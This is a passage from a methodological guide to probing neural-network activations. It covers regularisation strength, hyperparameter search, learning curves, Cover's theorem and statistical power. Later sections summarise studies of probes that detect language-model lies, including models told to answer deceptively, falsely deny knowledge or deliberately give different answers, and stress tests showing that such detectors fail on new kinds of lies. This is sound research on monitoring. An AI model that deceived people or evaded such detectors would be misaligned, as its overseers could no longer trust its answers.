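| C in LogisticRegression | 1/(Cn) | 1 |
| alpha in LogisticRegression, from version 1.10 | alpha/n | 1 |
| alpha in SGDClassifier | alpha | 0.0001 |

Moving alpha = 1 from one class to the other would make the penalty 10,000 times stronger in this case.

### The size of the activations

If a researcher multiplies every activation by 10, a probe with weights one tenth as large makes the same predictions, but its penalty is 100 times smaller because the penalty depends on the squared weights. C = 1 on the enlarged activations therefore gives the same classifier as C = 100 on the original ones. If one layer's activations are 10 times as large as another's, the same C regularises the probe on the larger activations 100 times less.

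Standardising removes this difference in scale, but representations of different widths still respond differently to the same C. If a model carries a signal in five identical entries instead of one, the probe can spread its weight over all five. Each weight is then a fifth as large, and the sum of their squares, and so the penalty, falls to a fifth of its original value. A wide representation that holds a property redundantly therefore gets a weaker effective penalty than a narrow one.

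### Weight decay in AdamW

Researchers who train probes with AdamW usually report a weight decay, which does not correspond to any single $\lambda$. In the usual implementations, each step changes weight $j$ as follows:

$$w_j \leftarrow w_j - \eta\left(\frac{m_j}{\sqrt{v_j}} + \kappa\, w_j\right)$$

Here $m_j$ and $v_j$ are the running averages of the gradient and its square, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\kappa$ is the weight decay. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The weight settles when the two terms in brackets cancel, which happens when $m_j = -\kappa\sqrt{v_j}\,w_j$. At the minimum of the L2-penalised objective, the gradient of the average loss is $-\lambda w_j$ for every weight. AdamW therefore acts as if each weight had its own penalty, $\kappa\sqrt{v_j}$, which is larger for weights with larger gradients. If the researcher adds the L2 penalty to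 the loss and uses plain Adam, Adam divides the penalty's gradient by the same factor as the rest of the gradient, so the minimum is still that of the L2-penalised objective.

Weight decay also needs enough training steps to have an effect. With no gradient, $T$ steps would multiply a weight by $(1-\eta\kappa)^T$. The Gemini study used a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.003 and 1,000 steps. Under the update rule above, decay alone would shrink the weights by 0.03%. The short training probably restricted those probes far more than the weight decay did.

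### More dimensions than examples

When a representation has more entries than there are training examples, infinitely many weight vectors can fit the training labels perfectly. They differ partly along directions in which no training example has any component. Weight along such a direction increases the penalty without changing the loss, so the penalised solution has none. Setting the gradient of the objective to zero gives

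$$w = C\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,h_i$$

The weight vector is a sum of the training representations, each weighted by the probe's error on it.

This formula also shows how C changes the probe's direction. When the penalty is very strong, the weights are close to zero, and the probe gives every example nearly the same probability, which is the share of positives in the training data. The sum then reduces to a multiple of $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, so the probe points in the difference-in-means direction. When the penalty is weak and the data are separable, only the examples near the boundary still have large errors, and the direction approaches the maximum-margin solution.

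A strong penalty pushes the probe's direction towards the difference between the class means. This difference averages over all the examples, so it is less sensitive to any one of them, but it ignores correlations between entries. A weaker penalty lets the probe use these correlations, though with few examples many of those it finds are accidental. The best penalty strength depends on the data.

### Sex and age in a gorilla recognition model

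*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) tested how much C matters when probing an image model trained to recognise individual gorillas without labels for sex or age. The researchers averaged the activations at each layer into 768 numbers per photograph, trained a probe for sex on photographs of 46 adult gorillas, and tested it on 21 adults that were absent from both the probe's training and the recognition training. At the best layer, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.91 on the new gorillas and 1.00 on the training set.

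Across the second half of the network, changing C moved the held-out AUROC by 0.008 on average, while leaving one gorilla out of the training set moved it by up to 0.016. A linear support vector machine, which has the same penalty on squared weights but a different loss, gave nearly the same scores and directions in these layers. The difference-in-means probe did much worse, with a peak AUROC of 0.77 for sex.

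That last result limits what can be concluded from the small effect of C. Logistic regression turns into difference-in-means as C approaches zero, so strong enough regularisation must lower its AUROC to the difference-in-means score. The researchers plotted results for C = 0.001, 0.1 and 10, but with a large training set even C = 0.001 is a moderate penalty. On 20,000 photographs, for example, it gives a $\lambda$ of 0.05, the same as scikit-learn's default on 20 examples.

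Stronger penalties lowered the AUROC in the earliest layers. Applying one strong penalty to every layer would therefore overstate how much better probes can predict sex from later layers than from the earliest ones. Either small activations in the early layers or a weak signal in low-variance directions would produce this pattern, and the study does not distinguish between them.

C also changed which photographs determined the probe's direction. For logistic regression, Nolting and colleagues identified the smallest set of training images that made up 90% of the total contribution to the probe. Young adult males, which are hard to tell from females, were about four times as common in that set as in the training data. We would expect this from the formula for $w$, because the probe makes its largest errors on ambiguous animals. The formula also implies that a weaker penalty concentrates the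 probe on fewer, more ambiguous images. So a claim about which animals define the direction can depend on C even when C hardly affects the AUROC.

They also trained probes on a single photograph per gorilla, which gave 46 examples in 768 dimensions. These probes still separated the sexes well in the middle and late layers across 32 random selections of photographs. A regularised probe can therefore be useful even when there are more dimensions than examples.

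### How one fixed strength can favour one model

The gorilla study covers one architecture and two main properties, so its small effect of C may not carry over to a comparison between models. The best penalty depends on where a representation holds the property. Near the minimum, if directions are uncorrelated, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ leaves a fraction

$$\frac{c}{c+\lambda}$$

of the unpenalised weight along a direction with curvature $c$. For a logistic regression probe that is still unsure of most examples, $c$ is about a quarter of the variance along that direction.

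With 1,000 training examples, C = 1 gives a $\lambda$ of 0.001. If model A represents the property in a direction with variance 1, its probe keeps 99.6% of the useful weight, while the probe for model B, which represents the property in a direction with variance 0.001, keeps only 20%. This can lower B's AUROC because the weights on accidental patterns in its high-variance directions barely shrink. If all the weights shrank equally, AUROC would not change. With C = 100, B's probe keeps 96% of the useful weight.

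However, the weaker penalty may give worse results for A. If A's low-variance directions contain only noise, setting C = 100 lets the probe fit that noise while barely improving its use of the useful direction. A study would then favour A if it used C = 1 throughout, and B if it used C = 100. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing among eight penalties separately at every layer.

### About 100 configurations per dataset

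Probes are small enough for much larger searches. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, tried about 100 configurations per dataset for probes that detect harmful prompts or classify sentiment. Their aim was to replace separate moderation models with probes that reuse the activations of the model that answers the user. They compared three ways of combining activations across all tokens and layers:

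- **Pooling** takes the mean or the maximum of each entry and has about 3,000 trainable parameters.
- **Scoring attention** learns how much weight to give each token and layer, with about 100,000 parameters.
- **Self-attention** also lets tokens and layers interact before it combines them, with about 35 million parameters.

They trained all three probes with AdamW. The hyperparameter search covered learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, weight decays from 0 to 0.05 and batches of 8 to 64 examples, as well as settings specific to each type of probe. Training lasted at most 10 epochs. They used validation data to choose the settings and to stop training early, and kept the test set for the final evaluation.

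On ToxicChat, a dataset of 10,166 prompts, the learning rate mattered most for the two simpler probes, pooling and scoring attention. Their area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a probe finds most toxic prompts with few false alarms, ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9 across configurations, while self-attention stayed between about 0.75 and 0.90. After tuning, the test scores on Llama-3.2-3B were much closer, at 0.812 for pooling, 0.854 for scoring attention and 0.898 for self-attention. Using one badly chosen learning rate for all three could have made self-attention's lead look several times larger than it was after tuning.

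Too little training probably explains much of the sensitivity to the learning rate. Ten epochs with batches of 64 take fewer than 1,600 steps on ToxicChat. At a learning rate of 0.00001, Adam can move a weight only about 0.016 from its starting point in that many steps. That may be too little to separate the classes in a pooling probe with 3,000 weights, while small changes to 35 million weights can add up. The researchers published this analysis only for ToxicChat, so the learning rate may matter less on other data.

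After tuning, the three probes ranked in the same order on two other language models. But the paper reports the number of configurations per dataset rather than per type of probe, so it is hard to tell whether each type had an equally thorough search.

In a separate experiment, Meyoyan and Del Corro varied the size of the self-attention probe but reused the other settings from their main results. On SST-2, a sentiment benchmark of short snippets, the largest version averaged 89.9% accuracy over three runs and the main version 95.4%. Their AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.990 and 0.992. The largest version therefore ranked the snippets about as well but sometimes placed its cut-off between the classes badly. Choosing settings for the largest version might have removed most of the difference in accuracy.

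### The best of n trials

A search can also produce a ranking reversal when both sides get the same number of trials. Suppose that half of all settings give representation A a validation score of 80 and the other half give it 84. Representation B is harder to train, so 90% of settings give it 70 and 10% give it 88. If a researcher draws $n$ settings at random and keeps the best, the expected scores are

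$$A:\; 84 - 4\times 0.5^n \qquad\qquad B:\; 88 - 18\times 0.9^n$$

| Trials | Expected best score for A | Expected best score for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0 | 71.8 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 77.4 |
| 15 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| 50 | 84.0 | 87.9 |

A wins when A and B get up to 14 trials each, and B wins from 15 onwards. If researchers who favour A run 50 trials on A and 5 on B, they can expect A to win by 6.6 points, even though B is 3.9 points better when both get 50.

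*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) recommends reporting the expected best validation score as a curve over the number of trials. If a share $F(v)$ of settings scores $v$ or less, the chance that all $n$ trials score $v$ or less is $F(v)^n$, which determines the expected best score. Researchers can estimate $F$ from the scores of trials they have already run, so the curve requires no further training. Dodge and colleagues also used such curves to estimate how much tuning went into earlier results. In one case they found that the baselines had received too small a budget, and in another they estimated that the original researchers had used about 18 GPU days without reporting it.

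*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that this estimator is biased downwards. Suppose that three trials scored 70, 80 and 90, and we want the expected best of two. The estimator in effect draws trials with replacement, so it can pick the same trial twice, and it gives 84.4. Averaging the better score over the three possible pairs of different trials gives 86.7. The bias matters most when $n$ is close to $N$, where repeated draws are common. Tang and colleagues also derived an unbiased estimator and found that bootstrapped confidence intervals for the original one are unreliable.

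The curve depends on the search range from which settings are drawn. If the learning-rate range suits one representation but misses most of the good values for another, the comparison favours the first even when both get the same number of trials. The same applies to the range for the regularisation parameter C when the representations' activations differ in size. If the best value found is at the edge of the range, better values may lie outside it.

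### Which data the search uses

The best validation score from a search usually overstates how good that configuration is, because the search selects partly for luck. If 100 configurations are equally good and their validation scores vary independently by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best one will look about 2.5 points better than it is, or 1.5 points better if there are only 10. Real configurations share a validation set and make many of the same mistakes, so the overestimate is usually smaller.

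If a researcher chooses settings on the test set, the reported score includes this inflation, which is larger for methods given more trials. In the example above, running 100 trials for one method and 10 for an equally good one would make the first appear about 1 point better.

Choosing settings on separate examples from the test distribution is less obviously wrong, but it changes what the score measures. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained probes on another safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and tested them on ToxicChat, the self-attention probe had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 72.9, compared with 84.5 when it was trained on ToxicChat. The lower score estimates how well the probe works on an unfamiliar kind of prompt. It would no longer do so if a researcher chose the penalty or the stopping point using labelled ToxicChat prompts, even if none were used to fit the probe's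 weights. Two probes are comparable on unfamiliar data only if their hyperparameter searches had the same access to that data.

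## Number of training examples

A learning curve shows how a probe's score depends on the number of training examples. To draw one, a researcher trains the same probe on, say, 100, 300, 1,000 and 3,000 examples from one dataset and scores each version on the same test set. The curve usually rises quickly and then flattens as the estimation gap shrinks.

A curve of probe performance against training set size shows the effect of data alone only if the researcher trains every probe to convergence and chooses the regularization penalty again at each size. Otherwise, a larger training set can also mean more training steps or a weaker penalty.

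### Curves that cross

Suppose that probes on two representations, X and Y, reach the following accuracies (the numbers are invented):

| | 500 examples | 50,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| X | 78% | 90% |
| Y | 83% | 86% |

Y scores 5 points higher than X with 500 examples, but X scores 4 points higher with 50,000. Both results are valid. The scores at 500 examples mostly show how easily a probe can learn the property from each representation, while the scores at 50,000 are closer to how much of the property a probe of that type can extract with enough data. Y is therefore the better choice for someone who has 500 labelled examples and wants a working detector. The comparison at 50,000 is more useful for finding out which representation separates the classes better.

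Two sizes are not enough to show where the curves cross. If each tenfold increase in data adds the same number of points, X overtakes Y at about 6,500 examples. But if the estimation gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as in Bottou and Bousquet's bound, the curves are

$$X:\; 91.3 - \frac{298}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad Y:\; 86.3 - \frac{74.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

and they cross at 2,000 examples. Both assumptions fit the table exactly, yet they disagree about which representation would win a study with 4,000 examples.

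The image encoders SwAV and MSN are a real case of crossing curves, since their ranking reversed between three images per class and the full ImageNet training set. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (2020) constructs an extreme theoretical case. Each input is a string of $d$ bits, labeled by whether the number of ones in a secret subset of positions is odd or even. One representation is the label with some random errors, and the other is the raw string.

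If the noisy label has an error rate of 10%, a probe on it reaches 90% accuracy after a few examples and never improves. A probe on the raw string does barely better than chance until its training set contains $d$ linearly independent strings. It can then find the secret subset by solving a system of equations, which raises its accuracy to 100%. If $d$ is 100, the probe on the noisy label is more accurate with 50 examples, and the probe on the raw string is more accurate with 200. The ranking by description length, a measure built on the learning curve, changes in the same way. The example assumes a learner that can solve such equations. Logistic regression could not learn an odd-or-even rule over several bits from the raw string with any number of examples.

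### Trained and untrained encoders

The amount of probe training data matters a great deal when the baseline is an untrained network. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) probed LSTMs (recurrent networks that read a sentence word by word) trained on language modelling, translation, predicting adjacent sentences or reproducing the input. They compared these with LSTMs whose weights were random.

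Their probe, a small network with 1,000 hidden units, predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags) or its CCG supertag (1,327 tags), which also describes how the word can combine with its neighbours. They trained it on 1%, 10% and all of the training sentences in a corpus of about 50,000 sentences. The table gives first-layer accuracies for an untrained network and for a language model that reads in both directions, along with a baseline that gives every word its most frequent tag.

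| | All sentences | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, language model | 96.7 | 96.0 | 94.8 |
| Part of speech, untrained network | 93.7 | 90.5 | 74.5 |
| Part of speech, most frequent tag | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Supertag, language model | 93.0 | 90.1 | 83.9 |
| Supertag, untrained network | 85.4 | 77.0 | 60.9 |
| Supertag, most frequent tag | 71.6 | 68.3 | 62.3 |

On parts of speech, the language model's lead over the untrained network grows from 3 points when the probe is trained on all the data to 20 points when it is trained on 1%. A researcher who used the full corpus might conclude that training a network hardly improves its representation of parts of speech. With 1% of the corpus, the untrained network does worse than a baseline that ignores context.

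Zhang and Bowman suspected that random weights transform the input but preserve information about its words. Given enough examples, a probe could then recognise nearby words from the network's activations and memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and probes on the untrained networks scored higher than those on any trained network. The untrained network's high tagging score on the full corpus therefore seems to depend a lot on what the probe learned about tags from its training data.

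The effect is easiest to see in the embedding layer, where each word has one fixed vector. A random vector identifies the word but contains no other information about it. With all the training data, probes on random embeddings reached 90.2% on parts of speech, about the same as probes on the language model's embeddings (90.6%). With 1% of the data, they reached 79.1%, compared with 89.7% for the language model's embeddings. The language model's embeddings place similar words close together, so a probe can presumably predict the tag of a word that it rarely or never saw in training.

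Some comparisons also reversed with less training data. On supertags, the untrained network beat the best autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) by 0.9 points with all the data, but lost to the best one by 1.9 points with 10% and by 9 points with 1%. Zhang and Bowman describe the same reversal at 10% for parts of speech, but in their results the untrained network is still slightly ahead at 10% and falls behind only at 1%.

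Their results also show two layers switching rank when the probe has less training data. In a translation encoder trained on five million sentences, the second layer scored 0.6 points higher than the first on supertags when the probe was trained on all the labelled data, but 3.9 points lower when it was trained on 1% of it. The encoder trained on one million sentences shows the same reversal, so chance is a less likely explanation. Researchers studying where syntax emerges in this network could name either layer, depending on how many labelled sentences they had.

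### Width and random labels

How many arbitrary labels a linear probe can memorise depends on the width of the representation, which is the number of entries in each vector. In 1965 Thomas Cover proved a theorem that gives the exact count. Take $n$ points in $d$ dimensions, in general position (any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent), and give each point one of two labels. Of the $2^n$ possible labellings, a linear boundary through the origin can separate

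$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula by adding one point at a time. If a boundary that separates the existing points can pass exactly through the new one, a tiny shift puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling yields two separable labellings. Otherwise it yields one. The number of labellings that yield two is $C(n,d-1)$, because forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension. This means that

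$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1)$$

and applying this rule repeatedly gives the sum.

Dividing the sum by $2^n$ gives the share of labellings that are separable. This share is also the probability of getting fewer than $d$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. If $n$ is no larger than $d$, that many heads are impossible, so every labelling is separable. If $n = 2d$, exactly half are. (A probe with a constant $b$ has one more dimension to work with, which hardly matters at these sizes.)

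With 3,000 examples, the number of heads averages about 1,500, with a standard deviation of 27, so the change from almost never separable to almost always separable is abrupt.

| Width | Share of random labellings that are separable (3,000 examples) |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | less than 1 in 10⁶⁰ |
| 1,450 | about 3% |
| 1,500 | 50% |
| 1,550 | about 97% |
| 8,192 | all |

If a representation has 1,024 entries and the labels are balanced, a linear probe that classifies all 3,000 training examples correctly has found some real regularity. With 8,192 entries, a linear probe can always classify them all correctly, whatever the labels are.

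The probe on the wider representation may still do well on new examples, as the gorilla probes with 46 photographs and 768 dimensions did. But even with the same settings, if there is no penalty, the loss at width 8,192 has no minimum and the weights drift towards the maximum-margin solution, while the loss at width 1,024 may have a single minimum. The wider representation may also need more data. Bottou and Bousquet's bound on the estimation error grows with $\sqrt{d/n}$, so the wider model would need 24,000 examples to match the narrower one's bound at 3,000.

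Cover's count gives all labellings equal weight, but the labels in a probing study should depend on the representation. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, worked out when separation occurs in that case for normally distributed features. There is again a sharp threshold for $d/n$, which is 0.5 for balanced random labels, as in Cover's theorem, and falls as the labels depend more strongly on the features. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (2024) confirms that a strong signal and a large dimension can together make data separable even when examples far outnumber dimensions.

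The threshold also falls when the classes are unbalanced. If 90% of the examples have the same label, it drops to 0.255 even for random labels. With 3,000 examples, that is 765 dimensions, so a representation of width 1,024 can almost certainly separate random labels. In Candès and Sur's simulations with 4,000 examples and this imbalance, the data were never separable when the ratio of dimensions to examples was below 0.24 and always separable when it was above 0.28.

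Candès and Sur's threshold does not depend on the scale of the features or on correlations between them, so standardising the features cannot change whether data are separable, but it does change how large the separating weights must be. Separating random labels may require large weights along directions in which the activations hardly vary. An L2 penalty discourages such weights, so a regularised probe may memorise much less than the theorem allows. Repeated vectors also limit memorisation. In an embedding layer, every occurrence of a word has the same vector, so a probe that sees only this vector must give every occurrence the same label.

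Researchers comparing models of different widths can project both models' representations onto the same number of dimensions, but the projection may discard more information about the probed property from one model than from the other. Learning curves for both models are more informative because they show whether the gap in probe performance is still changing at the largest training set size.

### A handful of positive examples

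The total number of examples can be misleading if one class is much rarer than the other. For instance, people who want to detect dishonesty in language models may have thousands of ordinary responses but only a few confirmed cases of dishonesty. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) tests how well probes work under these conditions.

They probed Gemma-2-9b for spam on emails from the Enron-Spam dataset and also tested these probes on text messages. They probed Llama-3.3-70B for honesty on MASK, a benchmark whose prompts pressure a model to contradict what it otherwise states to be true, and kept only examples for which the model appeared to know the right answer. They trained each probe on a small number of positives (spam or dishonest replies) and either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).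 Every test set was half positive and half negative.

The study covers 13 probes of four types. Linear probes used logistic regression. A second group of linear probes used 1,024 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero. Cosine similarity probes compared each example with the mean of each class, and an attention probe learned which tokens to weight. Each type except the attention probe had four versions, which combined the tokens in different ways.

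The table shows how much the extra negatives changed the average score of the five probes that had the highest AUROCs with 1 to 10 positives. Recall is the share of positives that a probe detects when it wrongly flags 1% of negatives.

| Test data | Positives used for training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
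| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

A simple calculation for the difference-in-means direction suggests why negatives help most when positives are scarce. If each entry varies within both classes with variance $\sigma^2$, random sampling gives each entry of the difference between the means a variance of

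$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{n_+} + \frac{1}{n_-}\right)$$

With five examples of each class, this variance is $0.4\,\sigma^2$. Raising the number of negatives to 1,750 cuts it to $0.2\,\sigma^2$, and so does using ten examples of each class. Extra negatives can at most halve the variance, because the uncertainty about the positive mean remains. With 100 positives, the variance is already so small that halving it makes little difference to the score.

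For the logistic regression probes, adding negatives also weakened the penalty. Tyagi and Heimersheim used C = 1 with class weights that keep the total weight equal to the number of examples. A probe with ten positives and ten negatives therefore had a $\lambda$ of 0.05, and one with ten positives and 1,750 negatives had a $\lambda$ of about 0.0006. Some of the improvement they attribute to the extra negatives could come from the penalty being 88 times weaker.

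They did not use validation data to choose settings for these results, since someone with five positives can hardly spare any. In a separate analysis, they chose C by cross-validation on balanced data, but those plots don't count the positives used for tuning, so a probe plotted at five positives needed more than five. The main results still rely on some labels from elsewhere, because they probed the Gemma layer that an earlier study had found best for its own probes.

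Tyagi and Heimersheim also asked another language model to write more spam based on the real examples. For the five best probes, doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC by 0.026 on average, roughly as much as doubling the number of real examples. Increasing the number of positives tenfold or twentyfold made the results worse, especially when there were very few real examples to imitate. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, so they contained less new information than the same number of distinct emails would have.

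In a comparison of Qwen3 models, the larger ones often needed fewer positive examples to reach the same score, although the trend was uneven. Larger models usually have wider representations, so the bound based on width alone would predict that they need more examples. Perhaps the larger models separated spam from other emails clearly enough to outweigh the effect of their extra dimensions.

### Transcripts of lies

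More training data usually helps a probe on examples like those in the training set but may not help on others. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) studied this in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained probes to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters, using 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model. In each transcript, a user asked whether a statement was true, and the model answered honestly or deceptively, as its system prompt instructed. The probes were small neural networks applied to the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

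Some of these probes used only the text of the reply or the probabilities that the model assigned to its words. Others also used the activations of one or more hidden layers, which the researchers averaged over the reply and projected to 256 dimensions. Going from 100 to 3,000 transcripts raised the AUROC by about 0.17 without hidden layers but by only about 0.06 with them. Probes with a single hidden layer reached an AUROC of 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, while probes without hidden layers reached only 0.90 even with 3,000. More data narrowed the advantage of hidden layers but, on average, did not remove it. For Mistral, however, more data could make up for missing hidden layers.

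The researchers then scored the same probes on three kinds of lies that were not in the training data. In the first, a model falsely denied knowing the answer to a question from a user with harmful intentions. In the second, it deliberately picked a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions. In the third, it claimed the opposite of its usual description of itself. With 3,000 transcripts and all the hidden layers, the average AUROC was 0.99 on the original kind of lie and 0.67 on the new ones. For Llama and Mistral, the probes detected the second kind no better than guessing, with AUROCs of 0.49 and 0.47.

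For probes with hidden layers, the AUROC on new kinds of lies stayed level up to about 560 transcripts and then fell, while the AUROC on the original kind kept rising. The overall loss from adding data was small, between 0.015 and 0.028 on average, and more data helped in two combinations of model and lie type. Probes that had only the reply and its word probabilities showed no comparable decline. This pattern would fit Goyal and colleagues' suggestion that more data lets a probe learn details specific to one kind of lie, though they did not test this directly.

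The transcripts also repeated the same statements many times. Each model had only about 450 statements, of which 70% were for training, so 3,000 transcripts covered only about 315 statements. A random sample of 560 transcripts would already include more than 80% of these, so adding more mostly repeated statements already in the training set. This repetition may have contributed to the decline on new kinds of lies.

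### Size and composition

If the property is correlated with something else in the training set, adding more examples of the same kind won't remove the correlation. More examples shrink the estimation gap, but they bring the probe closer to the best solution for the training data, which may use the wrong feature. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in a test of eight linear probes from earlier work on truth, lies and deception. The probes' training sets ranged from a single pair of answers to 129,776 responses.

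The main test used language models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the harder version, both the true and false answers followed the same instruction to play the character, so a probe could not distinguish them by whether they followed it. Another test separated compliance from truth. For example, the model was told to give a number in square brackets, and the probe compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square brackets.

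Larger training sets did not consistently produce better probes. On the harder character test with Llama-3.3-70B, the probe trained on 129,776 responses had an AUROC of 0.901, while one built from a single yes/no pair had 0.325. On the same test with Gemma 4 31B, the single-pair probe had 0.916, and another probe, trained on a larger set of honest and deceptive answers, had 0.171. On the compliance test with Llama, the probe with the largest training set had an AUROC of 0.032, so it almost always ranked the wrong answer in the correct brackets as more truthful.

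The eight probes differ in layer, token and example content as well as training set size, so an ablation on Llama gives a cleaner comparison. von Klinski and colleagues started with a probe trained on true and false statements about cities and Spanish words. They then added questions on the same two topics in which the system prompt told the model to give the wrong answer, so the model had to disobey it to answer truthfully. The AUROC rose from 0.885 to 0.975 on the harder character test and from 0.105 to 1.000 on the compliance test.

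The added questions also made the training set larger, and the researchers did not vary size on its own. But adding more statements of the original kind would probably not have had the same effect, because those statements included no cases in which the true answer broke an instruction. A researcher who wants to attribute a probe's improvement to the size of a new dataset has to compare that dataset with an equally large sample of the old kind of data.

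### Data used to fine-tune the model

The number of examples used to train the probed model is a separate variable from the number used to train the probe, because it changes the representation as well as the score. *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models* (Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2022) fine-tuned the language model BERT on datasets of different sizes and then probed its layers. One probe was trained to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Its accuracy on the last layer was 83.2% before fine-tuning. It fell by 29 points after fine-tuning on 364,000 pairs of questions, but by only 5.7 points after fine-tuning on 7,000 of those pairs.

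The number of updates to the model explained most of this difference. When Mehrafarin and colleagues gave both versions the same number of updates, the two accuracies differed by no more than 0.1 points. In a study that compares fine-tuning tasks with datasets of very different sizes, an apparent effect of the task could therefore come from longer training. Mehrafarin and colleagues trained all their probes for ten epochs with the same initial learning rate, so some of the 29-point drop could also come from activations that had become harder to fit with those settings.

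## Test set size and statistical power

Probes vary in quality depending on their training set, and the test set affects how precisely a researcher can measure those differences. The worse of two well-trained probes can score higher if the test set happens to contain more of the items it gets right. A researcher can predict the likely size of this error and so work out how many test items a comparison needs before running it.

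### The standard error of an accuracy

If a probe classifies a share $p$ of all possible inputs correctly, its accuracy on $n$ randomly chosen test items varies around $p$ with a standard deviation of

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error for an accuracy of 0.80 on 500 items is $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/500}$, or about 0.018. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side, so it runs from 0.765 to 0.835. Halving its width takes four times as many items.

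The formula assumes the items are independent, which is not true of many probing datasets. Suppose the 500 items are ten sentences from each of 50 documents, and the probe's successes within a document have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error is then about 0.042, more than twice what the formula gives. In the gorilla study, the held-out photographs showed only 21 animals, so more photographs of the same animals would have made the score only slightly more precise.

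A difference between two scores is noisier than either score. If two probes each score near 0.80 accuracy on separate sets of 500 items, the standard error of the difference is 0.025, and a gap of less than 5 points could easily be due to chance.

### Two probes on the same items

Researchers usually test both probes on the same items, which makes the comparison more precise. An item that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other, so drawing unusually many hard items lowers both scores but affects the difference between them less. A paired test accounts for this by comparing the probes item by item, unlike the calculation for separate test sets.

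Suppose that probes A and B classify the same 1,000 items as follows:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 60 |
| A wrong | 40 | 140 |

A has an accuracy of 82% and B of 80%. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for two classifiers, uses only the 100 items that exactly one probe gets right. If the probes were equally accurate, each of these items would be equally likely to favour A or B. With $n_A$ for the number that only A gets right and $n_B$ for the number that only B does, the test statistic is

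$$\chi^2 = \frac{(n_A - n_B)^2}{n_A + n_B} = \frac{(60-40)^2}{60+40} = 4.0$$

If the two probes were equally accurate, the probability of a value at least this large would be about 0.046. Treating the two scores as if they came from separate test sets would give a p-value of about 0.25 for the same data.

The result is still borderline. The value 0.046 comes from an approximation, and the exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 60 to 40 in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 0.057, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The confidence interval is more informative here because it shows that A's advantage could be anything from almost nothing to about 4 points.

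McNemar's test compares right and wrong answers, so it does not apply to AUROC. For AUROC, a researcher can draw test items at random with replacement, compute both probes' AUROC on the same draw, and repeat this many times to see how much the difference between them varies. Both methods treat the trained probes as fixed, so neither includes the variation between random seeds.

### How power depends on the number of items

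Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a real difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for at least 80%. As *NLPStatTest* (2020) notes, power analysis is standard practice in clinical trials but rare in research on language processing.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends estimating power by simulation before an experiment. To compare two probes, the researcher assumes a true difference in accuracy and a share of items on which only one probe will be right. The researcher then simulates many test sets from these assumptions and applies McNemar's test to each. The estimated power is the share of test sets with a significant result in the assumed direction.

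For example, suppose A alone is right on 6% of items and B alone on 4%. We can simulate test sets of 1,000 items by randomly assigning each item to "only A", "only B" or "same outcome" with probabilities of 0.06, 0.04 and 0.90. About half of these test sets give a significant result, so a study of this size would miss a real difference of 2 percentage points about half the time.

For McNemar's test, a formula gives nearly the same answer as the simulation. If $q$ is the share of items on which exactly one probe is right and $\Delta$ is the true difference in accuracy, 80% power at the 0.05 threshold takes about

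$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,q}{\Delta^2}$$

test items.

| True difference | Only one probe right on 10% of items | On 20% | On 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 | 23,500 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 | 5,900 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 | 940 |

Halving the difference between two probes quadruples the number of test items needed to detect it. Comparing probes that make similar errors, such as probes on neighbouring layers, takes fewer items than comparing probes that make very different errors.

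A small test set also distorts the differences it detects. With 250 items and the same two probes, we would expect exactly one probe to be right on about 25 items. These would have to split at least 18 to 7 for a significant result, which corresponds to a difference of 4.4 points. The true difference is 2 points, so every such result overstates its size by more than a factor of two. Some even favour the worse probe. If researchers publish only significant differences, small studies will make the differences between representations look larger than they are.

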